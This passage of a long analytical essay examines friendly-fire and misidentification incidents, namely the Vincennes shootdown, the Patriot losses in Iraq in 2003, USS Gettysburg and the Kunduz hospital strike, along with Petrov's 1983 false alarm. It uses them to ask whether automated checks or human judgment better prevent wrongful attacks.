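The more serious limitation is that the researchers gave no count of neutral aircraft wrongly attacked, the error that killed the passengers of Flight 655. They measured whether teams defended themselves against real threats, which the *Stark* had failed to do, at the cost of lives. The officers rated the "basis for assessment" panel highly for avoiding attacks on neutral aircraft, but that was their opinion. A team that defends itself more readily could also shoot down more airliners unless it has become better at distinguishing them from threats. The teams recognized critical contacts earlier, which suggests but does not prove that they had improved at this.

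The test also couldn't show which panel helped. A single arrow marking a climb or descent, which a later version included, might have provided much of the benefit at little cost. The eight teams worked in a laboratory, under no threat from missiles.

Later work under the programme added training. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision Efficiency* examined teams that had received both training and the aid, and proposed judging them on performance and workload together. Including workload is useful because two crews may score equally well in a test while only one has enough attention left for a sudden second attack.

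### Would a machine veto have saved the airliner?

Whether a veto by Aegis would have prevented the attack on Flight 655 depends on what would have triggered the veto. If Aegis had blocked any attack on an aircraft that was climbing inside a civilian corridor and sending a Mode III code, the ship would not have fired its missiles, because Flight 655 met all three conditions.

An attacker could also meet the rule's conditions. Crowe noted that a hostile pilot might send a civilian code or none, and might well fly in an air corridor, since corridors covered more than half of the Gulf. He also thought an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Once Iran learned of the rule, its pilots could have safely climbed towards an American ship until they released their weapons.

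A temporary block would be less dangerous, but it would still give an attacker time to approach. A 30-second hold would have let the airliner, flying at 380 knots, come more than three miles closer, and a fighter at 500 knots more than four. Rogers turned the key when the aircraft was about 12 miles away, already within the 13-mile range of Iran's Maverick missiles, and he believed his defences became less effective inside ten miles. If the aircraft had been an F-14, a 30-second delay might have determined whether the ship was hit.

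How much of that risk was worth taking depends on how likely an attack was. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. By Fogarty's figures, over 20,000 must have crossed between the Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on shipping, in February, and the day of the shooting. This flight was much more likely to be an attack than most of those, because it had left a military airfield and was heading for a warship during a gunfight. Iranian fighters had also threatened American ships during fighting in April.

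If an attack would have killed 35 sailors, roughly the toll on the *Stark*, and every life counts equally, Rogers should have fired only if he was about 89 per cent sure that the aircraft would attack successfully, because firing by mistake would kill 290 people. Without the false code and the false dive, it's hard to see how he could have been that sure. The calculation is unfair to him in that he didn't know how many people were aboard. His orders also didn't tell him to weigh lives in this way. They gave him an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect his ship, and he did not have to wait for the enemy to shoot first.

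A machine that could correct the crew but not stop them from firing would have avoided most of the drawbacks of a machine with a veto. If the large screen had shown "climbing, 12,000 feet" for this aircraft, it would also have shown a real attacker in a dive as diving, without delaying the crew. Rogers might have fired anyway, as Crowe believed.

The computer had a better opportunity to intervene earlier, at 06:50, when a crew member entered the label "F-14" into the system, which held no military code for that aircraft. It could have flagged the mismatch at once, without judging anyone's state of mind or understanding speech. The missing code would not have proved the aircraft civilian, since Iranian fighters had flown without one in April. But the crew would have had reason to question the label with four minutes left, before it had shaped what everyone expected to see. Such a check depends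 on accurate data, which the computer had on *Vincennes* but which Patriot batteries lacked when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

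## The Patriot missile battery in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down two friendly aircraft by mistake, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Unlike on the *Vincennes*, the error began with the machine, and people then acted on it.

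### How a battery chose its targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station. U.S. Air Forces Central describes a crew of three in the station: a tactical control officer, an assistant and a communications specialist. Software classifies each object the radar tracks, mainly by how it flies. The battery also queries the object's transponder through a military system called identification friend or foe (IFF), and the software treats a missing reply as a sign that the object is hostile.

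In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, helped study the system before it entered service in 1984. The studies suggested that its software was too "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, to fight aircraft automatically. At first, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

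That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scud missiles. A ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to direct each step of the defence, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident in the system after the war. The Army then gave operators less training and staffed the control stations with less experienced people.

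In 2003 the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They were not assigned to shoot at aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not respond to the identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and the Patriot crew fired. The missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*, 2003).

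The RAF's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). One was the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which covered the many types available worldwide and was so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could fit it. The board thought the definition should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

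Another factor was the Tornado's IFF transponder, which had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could send the encrypted query, Mode 4, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. The board also counted the missing codes as a factor, although a transponder without power would presumably have answered neither query.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

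Sources differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry estimated about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than ten seconds. The two estimates may measure from different starting points. The inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is better documented. An officer quoted by U.S. Air Forces Central said Patriot crews in general can have "as little as 30 seconds" to decide.

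*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so the crew had to approve the launch. They had little basis for refusing, because their screen showed a missile, the failed query seemed to confirm it, and they had no independent information. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have been a serious mistake if the missile had been real.

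According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew followed the rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense", and it attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules among the causes. That seems right, since the crew followed them and still killed two allies.

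### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. No missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* when Patriot batteries reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the defence from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley thinks the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries would then fire by themselves. The batteries fired and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the 30-year-old pilot of one of the jets.

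There are two explanations of what the system had detected. Central Command concluded, in a summary quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, that a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that headquarters then mislabelled its path. Hawley believes that radar interference produced a track where there was nothing. In his account, the interceptor flew to that spot, switched on its own seeker, found no missile and locked on to White's jet nearby. Other crews had seen phantom missiles. In another account in the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with a Patriot unit, described operators wondering whether a target was "a figment of a computer's imagination".

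Central Command's summary also implies that headquarters intended to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes it as saying that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile". If so, a person approved the attack on false information, as in the Tornado case, but if Hawley is right, nobody approved it. The commanders had added an approval step, but the order that prepared the launchers also released the missiles, so an officer could approve an attack without realising it. Semi-automatic mode would have kept preparation and firing separate, but slowed the response to real ballistic missiles.

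An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he could have aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging him in hindsight. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain permission, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. The order protected friendly aircraft but increased the risk that a missile would get through, though Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

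### Two in 11, or two in 41,000

The two aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. The other nine targets were ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* reports that Patriot destroyed all nine. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles killed anyone or did any damage.

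Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. This rate measures the risk to a pilot on each flight. The 18 per cent, which measures how far anyone should have trusted a Patriot launch, is much higher because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A system that wrongly attacked only one friendly flight in 4,500 would have fired at about as many friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

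Errors this rare are also very hard to test for. Testers would need about 120,000 realistic flights without a wrongful attack to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 41,000, far more flights than a few weeks of exercises can provide.

The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence units did not share what they knew, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating methods were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not conditions in which many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, although the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the power to refuse to fire.

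### Why the supervisors failed

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how operators could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

Hawley argues that automation gives operators a harder job while removing the practice they need to do it. Once software classifies the tracks, the operator mostly watches, and people are poor at watching closely for hours when nothing happens. She handles fewer tracks herself, so she becomes slower to notice an odd one and to take over. Because the software is usually right, she also checks it less. When it makes a mistake, she has a minute or less to work out what is happening, using skills she has seldom practised. Hawley concludes that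 an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever powers the crew formally has.

The Army's training and personnel practices made this worse. Its own inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills", and its personnel system moved people on before they became proficient. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had spent 12 years training control officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and their ability to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

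This evidence does not show whether operators lost skills by supervising or the Army never taught them those skills. Poor training alone might explain much of what happened, and Hawley's case study had no comparison group of crews who had worked by hand. In his favour, Hawley had set out the same dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. By his account, a senior technician on the Army's investigation later said that it "predicted everything that happened". He also spread the blame widely, including to his own profession, which had assessed Patriot for some 20 years, often concentrating on controls and displays, and had failed to raise the alarm about supervision. He concedes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error much better than how many will occur or when.

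If Hawley is right, testers should measure operators again after months of quiet shifts, not only when they are fresh from a training course.

He would keep the automatic mode because when dozens of ballistic missiles arrive at once, people who insist on checking each one could let some through. He wants crews who have learned from difficult cases when to trust the software and when to doubt it. That takes more training than the older manual systems needed, although buyers often hope automation will reduce training.

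### What changed after the war

The Army added oversight to the chain of command for firing decisions. It put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the software's classifications. It also rewrote the software, and a version called PDB-6 addressed many of the faults found in Iraq. The Army tried this version with a larger command post because it had decided that two people in a van could no longer run engagements. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry called for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

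Patriot's test results are discouraging. Hawley took part in the 2006 trial of the PDB-6 software and reported that simulated shootings of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent". The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that the software gave some operators more work and that some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In a 2017 trial of a later version, PDB-8, Patriot hit all five targets, but DOT&E judged that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. It had reached the same conclusion in the trials of PDB-6, PDB-6.5 and PDB-7. In a report between the 2006 and 2017 trials, DOT&E wrote that there was no money to fix the training and that management had decided to "accept the risk".

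Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems. Hawley disagreed a year later, saying that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Tests designed to be difficult don't measure how often a crew would err in war, and better procedures may have prevented mistakes that nobody recorded. But the training weakness persisted through four versions of the software.

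### How Aegis crews set the rules

The Navy automates a similar task differently. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how crews of ships with the Aegis combat system write "doctrine statements", rules that specify what the computer may engage and how much human approval each kind of target needs. A captain might allow automatic fire at fast, low objects approaching from a hostile coast and require approval for everything else. The crew can test these rules before relying on them and switch them on or off as the situation changes.

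Patriot's automatic mode was, in Hawley's words, "mostly an all-or-none" choice, with few points at which operators could influence it. The RAF board wanted a narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile for Iraq. Doctrine statements allow this kind of local adjustment. They also let people make judgments hours or days before an attack, when there is time, and leave less to a tired operator with a minute to decide.

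Rules written in advance still depend on what the ship can detect and on what its crew believes. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, an Aegis ship like the *Vincennes*, fired at two F/A-18s from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship's IFF had been faulty for weeks, and the network that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The watch team wrongly believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. In the Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little joint training and a lack of "forceful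 backup", meaning that nobody on the cruiser challenged the mistake firmly enough.

Air Force Times does not indicate that *Gettysburg* was firing automatically, so the case is not evidence against doctrine statements. It does show that unreliable IFF and poor information sharing, two of the three shortfalls the Defense Science Board had found in Iraq, endangered aircraft two decades later in a different service using a different system. The two services' error rates cannot be compared fairly, because their crews faced different threats and different amounts of friendly traffic.

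### Ukraine and the Middle East

Little is publicly known about Patriot errors in Ukraine. In August 2024, Ukraine was investigating whether a Patriot had shot down one of the country's own F-16s, according to a headline in DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in “Friendly Fire”* (2026).

Ground-based automation was not clearly to blame in the recent Middle East cases. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile attacks near the Strait of Hormuz, and that the pilot ejected safely. In March, three American F-15Es had gone down over Kuwait, and all six airmen survived. Central Command attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggested another missile battery. But people familiar with the matter told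 Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible. If they were right, the mistake was made in a piloted aircraft, and tighter control of automatic missile batteries would not have prevented it.

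## The Kunduz hospital and the record of mistaken air strikes

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The American gunship crew that attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz on 3 October 2015 had much longer. They watched the hospital for most of 68 minutes before firing 211 rounds at it. The hospital belonged to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity. The first American count was 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF (2016) put the dead at 42, including 14 of its staff.

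The fullest account is U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). Major General William Hickman led the inquiry, and his team had the gunship's video and recordings of the crew's conversations.

The Taliban had captured Kunduz on 28 September. American special forces and Afghan units fought their way back in and held the police chief's compound. On the night of 2 October, an Afghan unit planned to clear a building that belonged to the Afghan intelligence service, the NDS, about 500 metres southwest of that compound. The hospital stood in nearly the same direction, about 400 metres further on. An AC-130U, an aircraft that circles a target and fires guns from its side, flew in to support the Americans. Neither the American ground commander nor his controller, the soldier who directed the aircraft by radio, could see either building.

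### Coordinates and descriptions

The hospital had been on the American no-strike list for almost a year. MSF sent its coordinates again on 29 September, and at least 35 people received them by email. None of this information reached the gunship, whose crew took off 69 minutes early, without a briefing or a map of protected sites, because another aircraft had run out of ammunition. Headquarters emailed the hospital's location at 18:47, but the message had not arrived when the data link failed at 21:09. Nobody checked by radio whether the crew had it. The failed links also kept headquarters from following the gunship's sensors in real time.

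Over the city, the crew moved to a wider orbit to avoid a threat from the ground, and their sensors became less accurate. When the controller read out the coordinates of the NDS building, the camera pointed at a field about 330 metres west of it. The camera operator searched nearby and found a large compound, which was the hospital. The navigator asked whether this was the target, and 15 seconds later the controller said yes, relying on what the Afghans had said. The crew never read out the coordinates of the compound they were watching, so nobody on the ground could notice that they didn't match those of the NDS building.

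The gunship later moved back over the city. The camera operator entered the coordinates again, and this time the camera pointed at the right building, the NDS building. He said it looked like a county prison. The crew watched it for about eight minutes, and he told them he wanted to be completely sure of the compound before they declared anyone hostile. But the navigator, who handled communication with the ground, told the controller that the coordinates led to an open field, which was no longer true. He then asked for a description.

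The Afghans, speaking through an interpreter, described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The investigators remarked that this description would fit much of urban Afghanistan. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the only vehicle gate at the NDS building was on the south. The crew settled on the hospital, and one of them later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that it was the target. Before firing, they asked the controller to confirm that he meant the T-shaped building, and he did, though he had never seen it.

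### Chances to stop the attack

At several points, somebody had information that could have prevented the attack or cut it short.

| When | What somebody knew | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gunship arrived | Headquarters had the hospital's location | Nobody passed it on by radio |
| After the move overhead | The coordinates pointed to a different building | The navigator did not tell the controller |
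| During the watch | The crew saw nine people and no weapons | The navigator reported nine men without saying that they seemed unarmed, and the controller declared them hostile |
| About 02:02 | The crew could see the Afghan convoy 9 km from the target and not under fire | The ground commander ordered the strike believing that the convoy was pinned down near the target, and nobody corrected him |
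| 02:07 | The crew radioed the target's coordinates to headquarters | Nobody there acknowledged or plotted them |
| 02:19 | MSF phoned to say that the hospital was under attack | Officers asked the crew what they were hitting but did not tell them to stop |
| 02:25 to 02:33 | Headquarters realised that the target was the hospital | Officers went through the ground commander, and the ceasefire order reached the crew at 02:38 |

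The crew had time to keep asking questions. The investigators pointed out that the gunship had recently refuelled and that the convoy faced no threat. The crew were also confused about their orders. The controller had asked them to "soften the target", and the navigator told his colleagues he wasn't sure what that meant.

The people at the hospital could do little to show that they were harmless, because even ordinary behaviour could be taken as a sign that they were insurgents. One man told the investigators that, in his experience, insurgents try to act normally when a gunship is overhead and civilians do not.

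Finding the right building would not have made the attack lawful. The ground commander could order fire in self-defence, but he was using it to prepare the way for an Afghan assault, and that required approval from the top commander in Afghanistan. His only evidence that the Taliban held the NDS building came from the Afghans. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan concluded that he had no reasonable basis for treating either compound as a military target. A perfect targeting computer would only have redirected the shells to the NDS building, 400 metres away.

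### Larry Lewis's casualty studies

Larry Lewis, an American analyst, has studied such incidents since at least 2010, first for the US military. He summarised his findings in a report for CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations. Lewis found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, although civilians who die in air strikes are often assumed to be bystanders near a real target. Misidentification also killed soldiers. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties.

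In one of his cases, from Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw people digging on a nearby ridge. One seemed to have a weapon slung over their back, and none wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. They were girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their scarves. The attack on the girls killed one and wounded four.

In Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Image analysts at another site told the crew that children were present, but had no direct line to the troops on the ground. The crew did not pass on the warning, and described the scene as more threatening than the analysts had. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. As at Kunduz, the correct information did not reach the person who gave the order.

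Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) report in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* that human error caused the vast majority of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties. Lewis is a co-author, and Scholz co-wrote the 2005 Australian proposal. Their claim is broader than Lewis's figure of about half but compatible with it, because they count both mistaking civilians for combatants and failing to notice civilians near a real target as errors. In the other cases, commanders knew that civilians might die and judged the military gain worth it.

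The claim shows that people often make mistakes, but without a count of the times soldiers correctly held fire, it gives no error rate to compare with a machine's.

The labels are also open to question. Devitt and colleagues say that the Kunduz hospital displayed a red crescent and that the strike was in defence of forces on the ground. Hickman's team found two MSF flags on the roof but no red cross or red crescent. They also found no threat that anyone needed defending from. The ground commander had justified the strike as self-defence. If analysts accept such justifications without checking them, they can count an unauthorised attack as an honest mistake made under pressure.

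### What changed in Afghanistan after 2009

Rules introduced in 2005 for approving operations, and new directives in 2007 and 2008, failed to stop the incidents that caused the most public anger. In May 2009, an attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by the American estimate. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of the international force soon afterwards, made protecting civilians a priority. Planners began to look for alternatives to artillery and bombs, such as putting snipers in position beforehand. Surveillance crews spent more time learning what normal life in a place looked like, so that they were less likely to mistake it for hostile activity.

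Civilian casualties caused by the force then fell. Lewis found no apparent harm to the missions and no increase in casualties among the troops, and some operations became more effective. The war was also changing in other ways, so this before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall came from the new methods. Still, if soldiers had only become more reluctant to fire, more of them would probably have died. Better information could explain why civilian casualties fell without apparent harm to the troops or their missions.

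Lewis credits the improvement to moving judgments earlier, so that soldiers had fewer to make in the heat of the moment. Aegis crews do something similar when they write their rules before a fight. He argues that diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons should worry less about whether a human pulls the trigger and more about how many people are attacked by mistake. If autonomous weapons made fewer such mistakes, he suggests, using them might even qualify as a feasible precaution under international humanitarian law. This approach would divide initiative between humans and machines according to evidence, but his casualty studies provide data only on human mistakes, not on those of autonomous weapons.

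Kunduz shows how a correct early judgment can go unused. Somebody had decided a year in advance that the hospital must not be attacked, but the decision was stored in a database that the crew couldn't access.

### Policy behind the errors

The political scientist Neta Crawford objects to treating such deaths as a string of individual mistakes. In *Accountability for Killing* (2013), she distinguishes genuine accidents from "systemic collateral damage", deaths that nobody intends but that follow predictably from an army's rules, weapons and ways of fighting. Her third category is deaths that commanders foresee and accept as proportionate. Describing deaths as "human error" tends to merge the first two categories, which draws attention to the navigator rather than the people who wrote the procedures.

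Much of what went wrong at Kunduz fits her second category. The American planning process did not require anyone to consult the no-strike list, and two plans for retaking the city passed legal review without it. The controller was on his first deployment as a controller, and the gunship's crew had flown only one combat mission together. The ground troops had been fighting for almost four days with little rest, on a mission planned for 24 hours. Within four weeks of the attack, two headquarters had added the no-strike list to their planning process, which suggests that leaving it out had been a choice.

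That does not excuse the individuals. The navigator had the correct coordinates and disregarded them, and the ground commander broke existing rules. But the fall in casualties after 2009 supports Crawford, because new policies should have made little difference if the deaths had been mere slips.

Most of the evidence comes from the armed forces. Eckel (2016) reports in *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* that the Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry and that none of the 16 soldiers disciplined over the strike faced a court martial. CENTCOM accepts in its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* that some of them broke the law of armed conflict, but says that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

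General John Campbell, who appointed Hickman, was also the top commander in Afghanistan. Three days before the attack, he had asked pointed questions by video link about retaking Kunduz, and one officer concluded that failure was not an option. Campbell later decided which of Hickman's findings to approve, and he rejected several as unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike. Those findings are blacked out in the published version, so outsiders can't tell whether they concerned the kind of policy Crawford has in mind.

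However, Hickman's investigation was not a whitewash. He and his two deputies came from outside Afghanistan, his team interviewed more than 65 witnesses, and he found that the ground commander had "willfully violated" the rules of engagement.

MSF (2015) reviewed the attack itself, using staff debriefings, satellite images, emails and phone records. The two accounts disagree on how long the attack lasted. According to the gunship's recordings, it lasted 30 minutes and ended at about 02:38. MSF's staff estimated an hour or more, according to Dawn's *Staff fleeing Kunduz hospital shot in US airstrike, says MSF report*. At 02:56, someone from MSF was still asking for an end to the air strikes, according to text messages quoted by My Central Oregon. The recordings are probably more reliable on when the firing stopped, since people in a burning hospital may not have known that the attack was over.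 But the military held the recordings, and MSF acknowledged that it lacked "the view from the cockpit".

Few victims of air strikes have an international charity to log their phone calls. The soldiers in Kunar learned from the district police that they had shot girls. When nobody can report such a mistake, the dead may stay in the records as enemy fighters, and a count based on those records will miss these misidentifications.

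The Pentagon later tried to study these incidents more systematically. Under a plan adopted in 2022, it set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and help commanders apply them. In 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it moved to close the centre. Without such work, it is harder to know how often people make these mistakes, and so whether a machine would make fewer.

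### Errors a machine would catch, and errors it would share

Some of the mistakes at Kunduz were simple enough for a program to catch. The gunship's systems had both the controller's coordinates and the position of the compound the crew had chosen, so a program could have compared them without a data link. A warning alone might not have helped, because the crew already knew the two positions differed and had explained the difference away. It would have been better to block the guns until the controller had confirmed the compound's coordinates, because the crew would then have had to read them out.

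A program could also have checked the target against the no-strike list. A program on the gunship could have done this only if someone had loaded the list before take-off. A program at headquarters, which had the list, could have checked the coordinates radioed at 02:07, but it would have had less than a minute to raise the alarm before the first shell. An alarm after that could still have prevented most of the half hour of firing.

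A program would not have prevented other errors. If it had been told, wrongly, that the Taliban held the compound, it would have had no more basis for rejecting that information than the crew did. If it had searched the video for a walled compound with a gate on the north side, it would have picked the hospital too. It might also have missed a red crescent, had there been one, because, as Devitt and colleagues note, a coloured marking may not stand out to an infrared sensor.

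The no-strike list was itself incomplete. MSF had given the Americans four locations in Kunduz, but only the hospital was on the list that night. The other three went on it on 23 October, almost three weeks after the attack. Until then, a program that relied on the list would have raised no objection to a strike on any of them. (A later section takes up the strike on a school in 2026.)

Adding sensors doesn't help if they depend on the same mistake. Headquarters had a Predator drone over Kunduz that night, but it was watching a prison in the south of the city because officers at headquarters thought the Afghan unit was heading there. Machines can also fail to combine good information. In Lewis's account of the F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, an early-warning aircraft had already reported the jets as friendly, but the Patriot system did not match that report to its own track.

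Suppose a person and a program each check the same 100 wrongful targets, and each lets ten through. If their mistakes are independent, only about one target will get past both. But if six of each one's ten mistakes come from false reports that both rely on, at least six targets will get past both, and their agreement will make those attacks look safer than they are. Even a trial of the two together would reveal this only if testers gave both the same bad coordinates, outdated lists and mistaken informants' reports that they would meet in war.

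At Kunduz, the check that finally worked came from outside the military. MSF staff inside the building knew it was a hospital, and their phone call set off the chain of messages that ended the attack. Devitt and colleagues want a network that would carry such warnings to soldiers and machines before anyone fires. A later section examines this idea, along with weapons that can refuse an order.

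## Stanislav Petrov and soldiers who held their fire

The people who knew the truth at Kunduz were outside the chain of command, but Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who doubted the machine at a Soviet warning centre in 1983, was the officer on duty. He is the best-known example of the human as hero, although how much he prevented is disputed.

### What the computer reported

Petrov was working a night shift at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that received data from satellites watching American missile fields. The satellite network, Oko ("eye"), had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a siren sounded and the word "launch" lit up on a red screen. Petrov recalls in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Within minutes it had reported five missiles and the warning had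 changed to "missile strike".

The satellite had picked up sunlight reflected off cloud tops, and the software registered it as missile launches from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the program and found no fault. He telephoned headquarters anyway and reported a false alarm. He put his chances of being right at 50-50, and 23 minutes passed before he could be sure.

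Petrov doubted the alert for several reasons that the computer did not take into account. He had been told in briefings that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles. Operators watching the satellite's visual picture could not see a launch. Ground radar showed nothing early on either, but that proved little because it could detect missiles only well after launch. He also knew the software unusually well, because his main job was improving it. The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he found that suspicious.

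The small number of missiles was strong evidence that the alarm was false. Suppose half of all false alarms show only a handful of missiles, but only one real attack in 100 does. An officer who at first thought the alarm was ten times as likely to be real as false should conclude, after counting five missiles, that it was five times as likely to be false as real.

In an Associated Press interview, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), Petrov said he had no time to think about World War III and "had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was". He was correcting films and headlines, which tend to present him as a man who refused to start a war. His decision came from doubt about the sensor, supported by context, and had little to do with mercy.

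### How close the world came

The computer automatically passed the alarm up the chain of command. Petrov could then send an assessment, which he was instructed to base on the computer's readout, but he could not order or veto a launch.

According to the BBC, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Both views depend on assumptions about how Soviet leaders would have responded to a warning.

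Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that a launch was extremely unlikely. Soviet planners had considered launching on warning, before any enemy missile landed, and rejected it, partly because their radars could not detect missiles early enough. They planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. On receiving a credible alarm, the leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which connected the lines that would carry a launch order. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch.

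Earlier false alarms fit this account. In January 1978, a radar site commander showing his system to a visiting party official ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody began the launch procedure.

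Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet general, also doubted that Petrov's decision mattered much, for a slightly different reason. He told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for confirmation from radar, which is a less demanding condition than a nuclear explosion. Chatham House takes a middle position, arguing that Petrov calmed a situation that could have led to a preliminary command.

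Podvig has the better evidence about procedure. But the surviving record is fragmentary, and procedures are not a full guide to what frightened leaders would have done. That month, the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders seem to have feared a surprise attack. In an earlier article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig conceded that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the alarm.

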